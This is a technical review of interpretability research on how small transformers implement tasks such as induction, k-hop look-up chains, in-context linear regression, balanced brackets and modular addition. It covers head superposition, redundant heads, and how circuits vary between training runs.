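The idea of attention head superposition comes from a toy model that Jermyn, Olah and Henighan describe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". The rules shared the same earlier token, so another might be "if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A single head can't follow both rules just by attending to the 0 and copying from it, because what it copies depends only on the 0, so it would raise the same outputs in both cases. *An OV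 coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes this as the copying matrix receiving only half of the information. When there were more such rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads.

Two months later, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah found in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* that two heads can follow many of these rules with zero loss. One head always attends to the current token and makes the prediction that would be right if 0 had occurred, so 4 after 1 and 5 after 2. If there is a 0, the other head attends to it and contributes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head adds. After this finding, the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right description.

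A commenter on *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* takes the objection further, suggesting that if an algorithm doesn't divide neatly between heads, the researchers may simply have failed to understand it. The warning is fair because the number of jobs depends on how someone describes the task. Counting each rule as a job gives too many for two heads, while describing the task as "predict" and "cancel" gives only two. However, each head in the trained models took a share of the rules, so neither list of jobs matched the heads one to one.

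Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a clearer case. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data from five artificial heads, each with its own sparse attention pattern and copying matrix, and trained a model to compress them into two. The model gives each original head $i$ two mixing numbers, $m_i$, and uses them to combine both the attention patterns and the copying matrices. In the product, head $i$'s attention pattern acts on head $j$'s copying matrix with strength $m_i \cdot m_j$, which is interference when $i \neq j$. Some interference is unavoidable because five vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, but it does little harm if the heads are rarely active together. The trained mixing numbers formed a regular geometric arrangement. With dense copying matrices, the researchers mostly saw no superposition.

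This shows that superposition can help when jobs are sparse. But the model received the attention patterns as inputs and could combine them freely, whereas a transformer has to produce each pattern with a softmax. The result is therefore weak evidence about what gradient descent does in a transformer.

### Decomposing the heads of trained language models

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for head superposition in language models by training replacements for whole attention layers. Each replacement learns to reproduce the original layer's output using thousands of very small heads, called units here. Each unit can write in only one direction of the residual stream, and only a few units are active at any position. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 heads per layer, about 6,000 units replace each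 attention layer, and 64 of them are active per token.

The researchers then calculated how much each original head contributes to each unit, and counted how many heads it takes to account for 90 per cent of a unit. For about half of the units one head was enough. About a quarter needed two heads, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. (The main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25 per cent, but the detailed count in the appendix supports a half.)

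Induction shows both kinds of departure from the proofs. Path patching, which measures a head's influence along selected routes through the network, identified five induction heads in Pythia-160M, one of them much stronger than the rest. The units found by decomposition are more specialised. One performs induction only for the word "you", while others do so for last names or for Italian text. The unit for "you" draws almost equally on two of the five heads. A head can therefore contain many narrow induction units, including some that it shares with other heads.

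The method produces part of this result by design. Each unit writes in only one direction, so even a perfectly clean induction head that copies any of ten tokens would probably split into several units. The spread of one unit over several heads is better evidence of superposition, but it could also reflect redundancy, since two heads that do the same job would share a unit too. The units are not fully independent, because groups of 64 share the weights that determine where they attend, although the researchers often found distinct functions within a group. In early attempts, He, Wang and colleagues also failed to find units in different layers that work together as a previous-token head and an induction head do, so they have not yet recovered the two-layer circuit in the proofs from this decomposition.

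Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested superposition more directly in an 18-layer transformer. They broke attention into 100,000 features, each of which can draw on any combination of heads in its layer. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the model needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They call this a moderate update towards superposition and describe the work as preliminary. Features for induction mostly drew on known induction heads, often in nearly the same proportions. The comparison suggests that single heads are the wrong unit for many jobs in language models. It is weaker evidence about small transformers trained on one task, which may have more heads than jobs.

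### Heads of opposite sign

In all these cases, heads that share a job either contribute in much the same way or divide the work among themselves. By contrast, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that work only as a group, because some cancel part of what the others produce.

Their task gives a one-layer transformer a series of examples $(x_l, y_l)$ from a linear relation that changes with every sequence, plus a small amount of noise. The model has to predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$. From random starting weights, each head learned a simple form with one number for attention, $\omega_h$, and one for its output, $\mu_h$:

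$$\hat y = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_l \text{softmax}_l(\omega_h\, x_l \cdot x_q)\; y_l$$

In each head, $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$ had the same sign, so the heads divided into a positive and a negative group. The size of $\omega_h$ was nearly the same for all heads, and the $\mu_h$ summed to about zero.

To see why this helps, take the examples $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$, so that $y = 2x$. A head with $\omega = 0.1$ outputs a weighted average of the $y$ values, which is 4.13 for $x_q = 1$ and 4.26 for $x_q = 2$. Both are close to the plain average of 4, and no single scaling factor turns them into 2 and 4. A head with $\omega = -0.1$ outputs 3.87 and 3.74. Subtracting these from the first head's outputs cancels the plain average and leaves 0.27 and 0.53, and multiplying by 7.5 gives 2.0 and 3.97.

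For small $\omega$, the difference between the two heads is proportional to

$$\sum_l y_l\,(x_l - \bar x) \cdot x_q$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input. This is the prediction after one step of gradient descent from zero, corrected for the average input. He, Pan and colleagues prove that the learned model is close to the best possible predictor, apart from a scaling factor, and that one head does strictly worse than two or more.

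All positive heads have the same attention pattern, as do all negative heads, so only the sum of the $\mu_h$ within each group affects the output. The extra heads in each group are therefore redundant by the definition of doing the same job. But removing one can still cause a large error. If the example above uses two positive and two negative heads, each with its output scaled by 3.75, removing one negative head changes the prediction for $x_q = 1$ from 2 to about 16.5, because the average no longer cancels. A large effect from removing a head therefore doesn't show that the head has a job of its own.

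The theory matches the experiment closely because the researchers first observed the pattern in trained models and then analysed a model with only $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$ left to train. The agreement is therefore not an independent test, and the same is true of the reduced model of Nichani and colleagues.

He, Pan and colleagues also trained models on several regression tasks at once. When there were more heads than tasks, different heads specialised in different tasks. When there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, individual heads handled several tasks. An earlier proof had derived one head per task, but only for models with as many heads as tasks and a special starting point.

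### Why several heads learn the same job

Extra heads speed up learning, but a second head provides most of the gain. Singh and colleagues retrained their model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active. The model learned the task with any one of the eight heads, but later than with all eight. With Head 3 and any one other head active, the loss fell almost as early as in the full model. Gradient descent follows only the current slope, so a later gain in speed can't cause heads to duplicate each other.

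Spare capacity is a simpler explanation. While the loss is high, the gradient pushes every head that could reduce it towards the same function, and the loss does not penalise duplicates. Once the loss is close to zero, the gradients shrink and the weaker heads stop changing. This would explain why all eight heads gained some induction strength. Dropout, which encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, was not the cause, because Singh and colleagues did not use it. The regression models also fit this explanation, since the additional heads joined the positive and negative groups even though earlier work had found no benefit from having more than two heads.

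If all heads start by learning the same task, the one that learns fastest should become the strongest. Head 3 learned fastest alone and formed first in the full model, but Head 1, which formed second, was the third slowest alone. Across five random starts, faster heads tended to become stronger, though this correlation was weaker than the one between a head's strength and its accuracy on its own.

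Later heads might also form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Head 3 alone fails on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. Head 5 does not seem to have specialised in these, since its accuracy was 56 per cent on them and 65 per cent overall. They seem to be hard for both heads. When the researchers gave each head perfect attention, however, Head 3 made relatively more mistakes in copying two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. That comparison rests on only 58 mistakes by Head 3.

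The wiring between layers may also affect how much redundancy survives. In the three-number product, suppose two induction heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, and each depends on its own previous-token head with the same starting value. When the first head's numbers reach 1, the second head's are only about 0.08, and their product is below 0.001. If both heads instead share one previous-token head, their own numbers grow in fixed proportion, and the second head's contribution ends up at 81 per cent of the first's. Shared previous-token heads, like those Singh and colleagues found, would therefore help several induction heads form together. Real transformers are much more complicated, but one could test this prediction by training the same model with each induction head connected to only one previous-token head.

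## Look-up chains in deeper transformers: different runs, different circuits

An induction circuit performs one look-up, retrieving the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In some tasks, the result of one look-up is the starting point for the next. A deep transformer can divide such a chain among its layers in many ways, so different training runs can produce a wider variety of circuits than they can with two layers.

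### The k-hop task and the doubling construction

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study such chains in the k-hop task. One hop from position $i$ leads to

$$\text{find}(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : x_{j-1} = x_i \,\}$$

which is the position just after the most recent earlier copy of the token at $i$. The model has to output the token it reaches after $k$ hops. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary induction, except that the model uses the latest match instead of averaging over all of them.

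In the ten-token sequence d e c d b c a b f a, the first hop from the final a leads to position 8 (b), the token after the previous a at position 7. The second hop leads to position 6 (c), the third to position 4 (d) and the fourth to position 2 (e), so the 4-hop answer is e.

A transformer could make one hop per layer. After a first layer that copies preceding tokens, this would take $k$ more layers. The construction of Sanford and colleagues is much shallower because every position works at the same time, and each one can reuse what another has already found:

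| Layer | Position 10 attends to | What it then knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 9 | its preceding token |
| 2 | position 8, whose preceding token is a | the result of one hop (b) |
| 3 | position 8, which knows its own one-hop result | the result of two hops (c) |
| 4 | position 6, which knows its own two-hop result | the result of four hops (e) |

From the third layer on, each layer doubles the number of hops. Sixteen hops take six layers, whereas one hop per layer would take 17. Sanford and colleagues' construction uses only one head per layer, and the width of the residual stream does not grow with $k$. They also show that, if a well-known conjecture about parallel computing holds, any transformer that is small relative to $k$ needs depth of order $\log k$. A model that solves a long chain with few layers therefore has to combine partial results in some similar way, whatever training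 would otherwise favour.

### A convergence proof that needs easier examples

Sanford and colleagues leave open whether training finds the doubling circuit. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove that it does for a related task, k-fold composition. The task uses permutations, which are rules that rearrange $N$ items. Each step applies two of them:

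$$f(x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x)$$

The permutations $\sigma_i$ appear in the context and change with every sequence, while the permutations $\pi_i$ never appear and are the same in all the data, so the model has to store the $\pi_i$ in its weights. The context has one position for each pair $(i, j)$, which holds $\sigma_i(j)$. Since each position holds both an item and the item it maps to, the circuit does not need a previous-token head.

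Suppose $k = 2$ and the input is item 1, with $\pi_1(1) = 2$, $\sigma_1(2) = 3$, $\pi_2(3) = 1$ and $\sigma_2(1) = 2$. In the first layer, position (1, 1) attends to position (1, 2) and copies its value, 3, while position (2, 3) attends to position (2, 1) and copies its value, 2. In the second layer, position (1, 1) uses the 3 to find position (2, 3) and copies the 2, which is the answer. Each further layer doubles the number of steps, so the construction has $\log_2 k + 1$ layers.

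Wang, Nichani and colleagues first prove that this circuit is very hard to find from k-fold examples alone. They consider learners that see the data only through averages with limited accuracy, a standard stand-in for gradient descent. Such a learner needs either a number of queries or an accuracy that grows exponentially with $k$. Roughly, this is because a partly correct set of hidden permutations predicts the final answer no better than chance, so the averages don't show that the learner is getting closer.

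Easier examples remove this obstacle. In the first convergence theorem, training goes through a curriculum of chains with 1, 2, 4 and finally $k$ steps. At each stage, the attention matrices take one large gradient step and the output layer takes another. The theorem guarantees nearly exact answers on every input, with a number of examples of order $k^4 N^6$ per stage, apart from logarithmic factors. (For $k = 16$ and $N = 5$ this is about a billion before any constants, so the guarantee is polynomial but not economical.)

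In a second theorem, a mixture of all these chain lengths replaces the curriculum. The layers still learn in order. An untrained layer attends evenly to everything and outputs an average that contains no information about the particular input, so the layer above gets almost no gradient until the lower one has learned its part.

The setup determines in advance which layer does which job. The attention matrices start at zero, but the researchers fix the value matrices in the form the construction requires, and each chain length has its own output layer, which reads from only one attention layer. Each attention layer has exactly one head, and there are no spare layers. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can learn the right attention at each layer, but not that it would choose doubling if the layers' jobs were not fixed.

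The experiments leave that question open too. Wang, Nichani and colleagues trained the theorem's model on chains of 8 and 16 steps, and the losses fell to zero as predicted. They then trained a standard transformer with learned embeddings, feed-forward layers and layer normalization on 4-step chains, using 100,000 examples. It learned the task from a mixture of 1-, 2- and 4-step chains, but failed when every training example had four steps. This supports the claim about the data, but the researchers report only losses for the standard model, so it could have solved the 4-step chains with a different circuit.

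### Comparing trained attention with the doubling steps

Sanford and colleagues looked inside standard models. They trained GPT-2-style transformers, with two to six layers and four heads per layer, on sequences of length 100 over four symbols. Each sequence began with a number $k$ from 0 to 16, the number of hops the model had to make, so the training data included both easy and hard examples.

Each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops that the models could handle. The four-layer model did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the six-layer model up to 16, the largest number tested. The researchers regard this as an exact match with their theorem, which gives $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers for $k$ hops. But rounding down would allow five layers to handle 15 hops. The look-up steps in the construction reach only $2^{L-2}$ hops with $L$ layers, which fits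 the trained models better, so the formula should apparently round up for numbers between powers of two.

This threshold suggests doubling but says little about individual heads. To examine those, Sanford and colleagues compared each head's attention matrix $A$ with a matrix $B_j$ that has a 1 wherever a position would attend exactly $j$ hops back:

$$\langle A, B_j \rangle = \frac{\lVert A \odot B_j \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert\, \lVert B_j \rVert}$$

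Here $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the matrices, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. A head that always attends to the predicted position scores 1. A head that puts 80 per cent of its attention there and spreads the rest thinly scores about 0.8, while one that attends evenly to 50 positions scores about 0.003. A high score is therefore very unlikely to occur by chance.

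In the six-layer model on a 16-hop sequence, selected heads came close to the construction in almost every layer:

| Layer | Construction attends to | Head in the trained model attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | previous position | previous position |
| 2 | 1 hop back | 1 hop back |
| 3 | 1 hop back | 1 hop back |
| 4 | 2 hops back | 2 hops back |
| 5 | 4 hops back | 3 hops back |
| 6 | 8 hops back | 8 hops back |

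The exception in layer 5 matters because the steps build on each other. In the construction, layer 5 attends 4 hops back and copies the result of 4 more hops from there, which lets the last layer attend 8 hops back. A head that attends 3 hops back would reach only 7 in total. One of the other three heads in that layer probably supplies the missing result, in which case the heads in the table are not the whole circuit.

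Sanford and colleagues say that this comparison is not conclusive, since it covers one model, one task and one input. They also averaged the scores over ten inputs for each number of hops, for both the six-layer and the four-layer model. The four-layer model fitted the construction well on 4-hop chains, with heads that attend 1 hop back in layers 2 and 3 and 2 hops back in layer 4. On 16-hop chains, where it got 61 per cent of the tokens wrong, none of its heads beyond the second layer clearly matched any number of hops. So the clear attention patterns appeared where the model succeeded, as one would expect if it relied on them. But the researchers did not test this by removing or replacing heads, so the evidence is correlational.

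The averages also show two differences from the construction. Many heads in the four-layer model attended 1 or 2 hops back, far more than the single head per layer that the construction uses. In the last layer of the six-layer model, one head attended 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops back depending on how many hops the task required. The construction builds a separate network for each $k$, so none of its heads changes how far back it attends.

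Sanford and colleagues also trained models with the same architecture on only 1,000 sequences, which they reused throughout training. They examined two of these models on 3-hop chains, and neither had learned doubling. The six-layer model, which did much better than the four-layer one, apparently made one hop in each of its last three layers. Making three hops this way takes no more layers than doubling does, so limited depth did not favor doubling.

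### Twelve layers for three look-ups

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, gave transformers far more layers than they needed for a retrieval task. The context contains pairs of tokens that form chains. If the pairs C D, B C and A B appear in that order and the final token is A, the chain leads from A to B, C and D. Each sequence interleaves four chains, and every token is a fresh random vector, so the model can't memorise them.

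Muşat also found that models needed an easier target to learn the task. Training worked when the target contained every token along the chain. When models had to output only the last token of a three-step chain, none of 64 models with one to eight layers learned the task. Their errors stayed above 0.7, where averaging the four possible answers would give an error of 0.75.

Muşat then trained three transformers on three-step chains, each with 12 layers and one head per layer. All three reached a mean squared error below 0.01, compared with 1 for always answering with zeros. Most of their heads did nothing useful. In each model, the first useful head linked the two tokens of every pair, much as a previous-token head does. The rest of the circuit was very different from model to model.

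Even a short chain leaves several choices open. Once a first head has linked the pairs, three more heads can do the look-ups in at least three ways:

- The final A finds B, then C, then D.
- The C in the pair B C first finds D. The final A then finds B, and finally collects C and D together.
- The B in the pair A B first finds C. The final A then collects B and C together, and finally finds D.

These three circuits are illustrations, not ones that Muşat recovered, but each gives the right answer with four heads. The heads can also be in different layers. There are 495 ways to choose four layers out of 12, so even runs with the same sequence of look-ups would rarely use the same layers.

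All three trained models used four heads, although Muşat points out that three are enough. After the first head has linked the pairs, a second can make one look-up from every position at once. The final A then holds B, the B in A B holds C, and the C in B C holds D. A third head lets the final A attend to that C and collect both C and D. The doubling construction uses the same kind of parallelism. With 12 layers available, the models didn't need it, and training produced longer circuits.

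Muşat proposed the circuits based on attention maps, then tested them by ablation. In heads that seemed idle, Muşat spread the attention evenly or made each position attend only to itself. In each useful head, Muşat put all the attention on the position specified by the proposed circuit. With all these replacements, the error rose but stayed below 0.05 in every model. Removing any useful path as well raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, except for the first head, where it was between 0.05 and 0.1.

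This is stronger evidence than attention maps alone, because it shows that the proposed routes carry nearly all the information the answer needs. But it doesn't test how the heads find the positions they attend to. Muşat fixed the later heads' attention by hand, which removed the need for the links that the first head writes. The small effect of removing the first head is therefore expected in this test, even if the original model depended on that head completely.

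For four-step chains, Muşat trained one transformer with 24 layers and no feed-forward layers. It reached an error of 0.031, which rose to 0.045 after the same replacements. Its circuit was more complex, with several paths connecting the same positions, and developed one step at a time. After a long plateau, heads in layers 14 and 21 together formed an induction circuit that retrieved the first token of the chain. A head in layer 22 then began to retrieve the second token, and heads in layers 23 and 24 the third and fourth, with each new head reusing the earlier ones.

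This order looks more like one hop per layer than like doubling. The difference may come from the training targets as well as the number of layers. Muşat rewarded the model for every token along the chain, while Wang, Nichani and colleagues used a curriculum that rewards exactly the partial results doubling uses, those after 1, 2 and 4 steps. Sanford and colleagues trained on every number of hops but had few layers to spare. None of the three groups varied the depth and the mixture of chain lengths separately to show which determines the circuit.

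### A small set of directions

A proof that covers many possible circuits could help explain why runs differ. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier result that confined a two-layer model to 19 free numbers. The new theorem covers attention-only transformers with any number of layers and heads, on a broad class of tasks in which the context is a list of short blocks of tokens. These tasks include single look-ups, k-hop chains and matching on several tokens.

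The theorem describes an invariant manifold, a set of weights that training never leaves once it has started there. On this manifold, every attention matrix is a sum of simple actions, and training can change only their strengths. Each action reads a token or position that some combination of earlier heads has copied, applies an elementary step to it, and matches the result against something that earlier heads have copied elsewhere. For blocks of two tokens, the elementary steps are "same token", "associated token", "same position" and "previous position". Associated tokens are fixed pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as a first name and a surname.

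The proof needs six assumptions. Three concern the data:

- Swapping associated pairs with one another leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged.
- Each block has a random position offset, so distances between blocks carry no information.
- Tokens without an associated partner get new random vectors in every sequence.

The other three concern the model. The token and position vectors are all at right angles to each other, each head has a single merged query-key matrix, and the transformer is disentangled, with each head's slot fixed in advance. As in the earlier proof, the gradient is averaged over the whole data distribution.

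Musat and colleagues argue that the result extends to feed-forward layers and layer normalization, but this part is less convincing. The argument for feed-forward layers requires that rotating the position vectors before the nonlinear function has the same effect as rotating them afterwards. Functions that act on each coordinate separately, such as the usual GELU, don't generally have this property. The researchers only sketch the argument for trainable value matrices.

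The manifold is small only in shallow models. With one head per layer and blocks of two tokens, it has 28 dimensions for two layers and 100 for three, then roughly quadruples with each added layer, reaching about 22 million for 12. The number of separate slots would also grow to 4,096, far more than fit into the 128 dimensions of Muşat's 12-layer models. The theorem therefore can't be applied directly to those models, even though they perform the right kind of task.

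More basically, the theorem doesn't prove that training moves random starting weights onto the manifold, and neither does the 19-number result. Musat and colleagues state that they show this only empirically. In their experiments, the weights of two-layer transformers became aligned with the manifold during training.

### Four directions in two layers

In the two-layer model, learning was concentrated in four of the 28 directions. Three form the induction circuit and correspond to the three numbers that grew large in the earlier 19-number model. The fourth, $\delta$, outputs the current token's associated partner from memory, without using the context. Ablations confirmed that the first three alone are enough to answer from the context and that $\delta$ alone is enough to answer from memory. When the researchers forced the weights back onto these four directions after every training step,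 the model learned in much the same way as it did without this restriction.

The memorized answer came first, because it needs only one direction to grow instead of three. It then slowed down the induction circuit. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, which have no partner to memorise, and let $f_v$ be the share of the other queries in which the usual partner is wrong. Musat and colleagues prove that once $\delta$ is large, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

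$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v$$

of its former size, apart from errors that vanish for large vocabularies. If 10 per cent of queries are rare and the usual partner is wrong in 20 per cent of the rest, the fraction is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. Repetition works in the other direction. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large.

The induction circuit then has to learn from the examples that memory gets wrong, a delay that a proof about induction alone would miss.

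### Three induction circuits in three layers

A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can hold the same induction circuit in three places. The previous-token head and the induction head that follows it can be in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three placements give the same answers, but their weights differ, and the usual symmetries of reordering heads within a layer or rotating the residual stream can't turn one into another.

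Musat and colleagues varied two starting values and recorded which circuit won. The first, $\beta$, is the strength with which the layer-2 head matches tokens copied by layer 1. The second, $\beta''$, is the strength with which the layer-3 head matches tokens copied by layer 2. One might expect each circuit to win when its own parts start out strong, but this was only partly true:

| Winning circuit | Its own matching strength | Starting values that favoured it |
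|---|---|---|
| layers 2 and 3 | $\beta''$ | large $\beta''$ |
| layers 1 and 3 | a third value, $\beta'$ | larger $\beta$ |
| layers 1 and 2 | $\beta$ | large $\beta$ and large $\beta''$ |

The researchers explain this by competition. The first and third circuits in the table don't help each other grow, because one uses the layer-2 head to copy previous tokens and the other uses it for induction. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share their previous-token head, so progress on one also helps the other. A large $\beta''$ might then help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. The boundaries between the regions where each circuit wins fit this account: they were sharp between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and each of the others, but gradual between the two that share a head, where a mixture of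 both can survive.

The explanation is plausible. The researchers offer it cautiously, and they find that the training curves of 12 random starts appear to support it. A more direct test would hold $\beta''$ at zero after the first part of training and check whether the circuit in layers 1 and 2 is then replaced by another. The experiment already shows that small differences at the start can determine where the circuit forms. A convergence proof that specifies one starting point would predict one circuit, and could be correct for that start even if many ordinary runs end in one of the other two.

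### Extra directions in two-hop circuits

Musat and colleagues also used the manifold to recover circuits from deep attention-only transformers with one head per layer, trained on two-hop chains. They projected the trained weights onto the manifold, then removed every direction that did not affect performance. This left a list of actions, such as "match the token copied by head 1", which is more specific than a list of heads.

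The two circuits they show contain more directions than the task requires. A few "aiding" directions raise accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A method that only keeps or removes whole heads would not detect them, because they lie inside heads that the circuit needs anyway. A trained model can therefore follow the same route from token to token as a construction, and pass the same head-by-head ablations, while having additional terms in its attention matrices.

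## Balanced brackets and modular addition: tasks with several known solutions

Researchers know several circuits that solve induction and look-up chains, but not all the possible ones. Two other small tasks allow a more systematic comparison. For balanced brackets, a theorem describes the second-layer attention that a certain kind of transformer must have to predict perfectly. For modular addition, researchers have reverse-engineered many trained networks and still disagree about whether the networks contain one algorithm or two.

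### Brackets that cancel

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies strings of brackets of several types that close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The depth, which is the number of brackets still open at any point, has a fixed upper limit. The model predicts the next bracket, and a closing bracket must match the type of the most recent bracket still open.

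A programmer would solve the balanced-bracket task with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. The obvious counterpart in a transformer is a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had reported such heads in trained models, and a known two-layer construction uses one.

Wen and colleagues ask what second-layer attention has to look like if the first layer's output at each position depends only on that bracket's type and depth. They call this a minimal first layer. Let $o$ be the first layer's output for an opening bracket, $c$ its output for the matching closing bracket, and $q$ and $q'$ its outputs for any two closing brackets from which the model might be predicting, with at least one bracket still open. The balance condition is

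$$(o - c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(q - q') = 0$$

for every matching pair and every choice of $q$ and $q'$. In other words, an opening bracket's attention score exceeds its partner's by the same amount wherever the model is predicting from. The condition doesn't restrict which brackets get the most attention.

A constant difference in scores means a constant ratio of attention weights, which is enough to make matched pairs cancel. Take the prefix "[()()", where only the square bracket is still open. Suppose each "(" gets twice as much attention as the ")" that closes it. If the value matrix turns "(" into a vector $v$ and ")" into $-2v$, each pair contributes nothing to the sum, and only the contribution of "[" remains. Layer normalization restores it to full size, and the feed-forward network identifies its type. With equal attention, the values $v$ and $-v$ also cancel. Wen and colleagues prove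 that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate these strings at any length.

The proof that balance is necessary works by inserting more and more matched pairs. If each pair leaves even a small remainder, the remainders add up. After normalization they outweigh the contribution of the bracket that is still open, and the model can no longer determine that bracket's type. The converse result is narrower, showing that balance is sufficient in a construction with linearly independent first-layer outputs and a six-layer feed-forward network after the second attention layer.

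A version of the theorem for strings of limited length $N$ allows a remainder of order $1/N$ but requires an extremely low loss. With two bracket types, a maximum depth of four and an even chance of opening or closing, the shortest length it covers is 33 tokens. At that length, the loss would have to be within about $2 \times 10^{-40}$ of the optimum, if the bound is a distance from the optimum. No ordinary training run gets that close, so the theorem shows what good models should approach but doesn't describe trained ones.

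### What training produced

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy. Their second-layer attention patterns varied with the random initialization, learning rate and positional encoding, and most were not stack-like.

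The researchers measured the variation by summing the squared differences between two models' attention matrices on the same string. Over 40 random starts, the average on one 16-bracket string was 2.20 with a position code and 2.27 without one. Random attention patterns gave 2.85, and the researchers conclude that the trained heads tend to be very different. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random patterns are diffuse. Two heads that each put all their attention on one bracket per position would score 2 if they chose different brackets at just one position. The results on unfinished strings are more convincing, because the averages were 11.92 and 14.51, and some models attended mainly to the current position while others attended mainly to the first.

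In three-layer models trained on two bracket types with a maximum depth of four, variation between runs averaged 0.07 in the first layer, 5.1 in the second and 24.1 in the third. The first layer varied little because its attention was close to uniform in every run.

When the researchers supplied a minimal first layer, with a separate direction for every combination of type and depth, the variation on the 16-bracket string fell from about 2.2 to 0.24. This constraint made runs of the same set-up more alike, but other ways of encoding type and depth still led to visibly different patterns, so more than one solution remained. Staged training imposes a similar constraint, so convergence proofs that assume it may leave out much of the variation that joint training would produce.

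The models also differed more than their accuracy suggests. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, conventionally trained models were far from perfect, so they had not learned the balanced solution. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty for any change in the output when a block of matched brackets is placed before the string. This made the attention more balanced and improved accuracy on long strings. Without the penalty, models with more balanced attention also tended to do better on long strings, but this correlation disappeared when the researchers used unfinished strings.

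### Why one head or one matrix can mislead

Wen and colleagues call a method myopic if it examines parts of a network in isolation. Their simplest argument against such methods is that a head that attends uniformly to all tokens looks idle but can still be essential. A head can also look useful when the task doesn't need it. They trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input, and some of its heads attended to closing brackets or avoided one bracket type, which looks like parsing. But copying needs no attention, because the residual stream already carries each bracket to the output.

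Their argument about weights uses a large random transformer with four times as many layers as some target transformer. With high probability, the large transformer can be pruned, by setting some of its weights to zero, so that it approximates the target. The spare layers only pass their input on and can be at any depth. So for any single matrix in the large network, there are two pruned versions that share it but approximate quite different transformers. Inspecting that matrix alone would not reveal which function the network computes.

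The result doesn't show that training produces such pairs. It also doesn't apply to methods that trace several parts together, as Wen and colleagues point out. As with mixed heads, a mismatch in one attention map is weak evidence of a different computation, here because a pair cancels only through the combined effect of attention and values.

### One sum, two algorithms

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms for the task. Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150.

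The clock algorithm adds the two angles. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. In coordinates, adding the angles means multiplying their cosines and sines, and Zhong and colleagues assume that the attention mechanism does the multiplication.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is at 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which again corresponds to 2. ReLU neurons, which replace negative inputs with zero, can compute absolute values. They can therefore approximately double an angle, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

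If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Three sums that all equal 2 modulo 12 show its effect:

| Sum | Midpoint | Clock scores for 2 and 3 | Pizza scores for 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
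| 1 + 1 | on the rim | 1 and 0.87 | 1 and 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | halfway to the centre | 1 and 0.87 | 0.50 and 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | at the centre | 1 and 0.87 | 0 and 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because every such pair has the same midpoint, the circle's centre. Trained networks reduce the problem by placing the numbers on several circles at different frequencies, so that different pairs are opposite on each circle. A pizza network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in its embeddings, and 91.4 per cent when they left three.

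*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports the pizza algorithm in a study of training dynamics, and *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a ReLU construction whose embedding weights resemble the algorithm's.

### Moving between clock and pizza

Zhong and colleagues moved their models from one algorithm to the other with a single number, the attention rate $\alpha$. They replaced each attention matrix $M$ with

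$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

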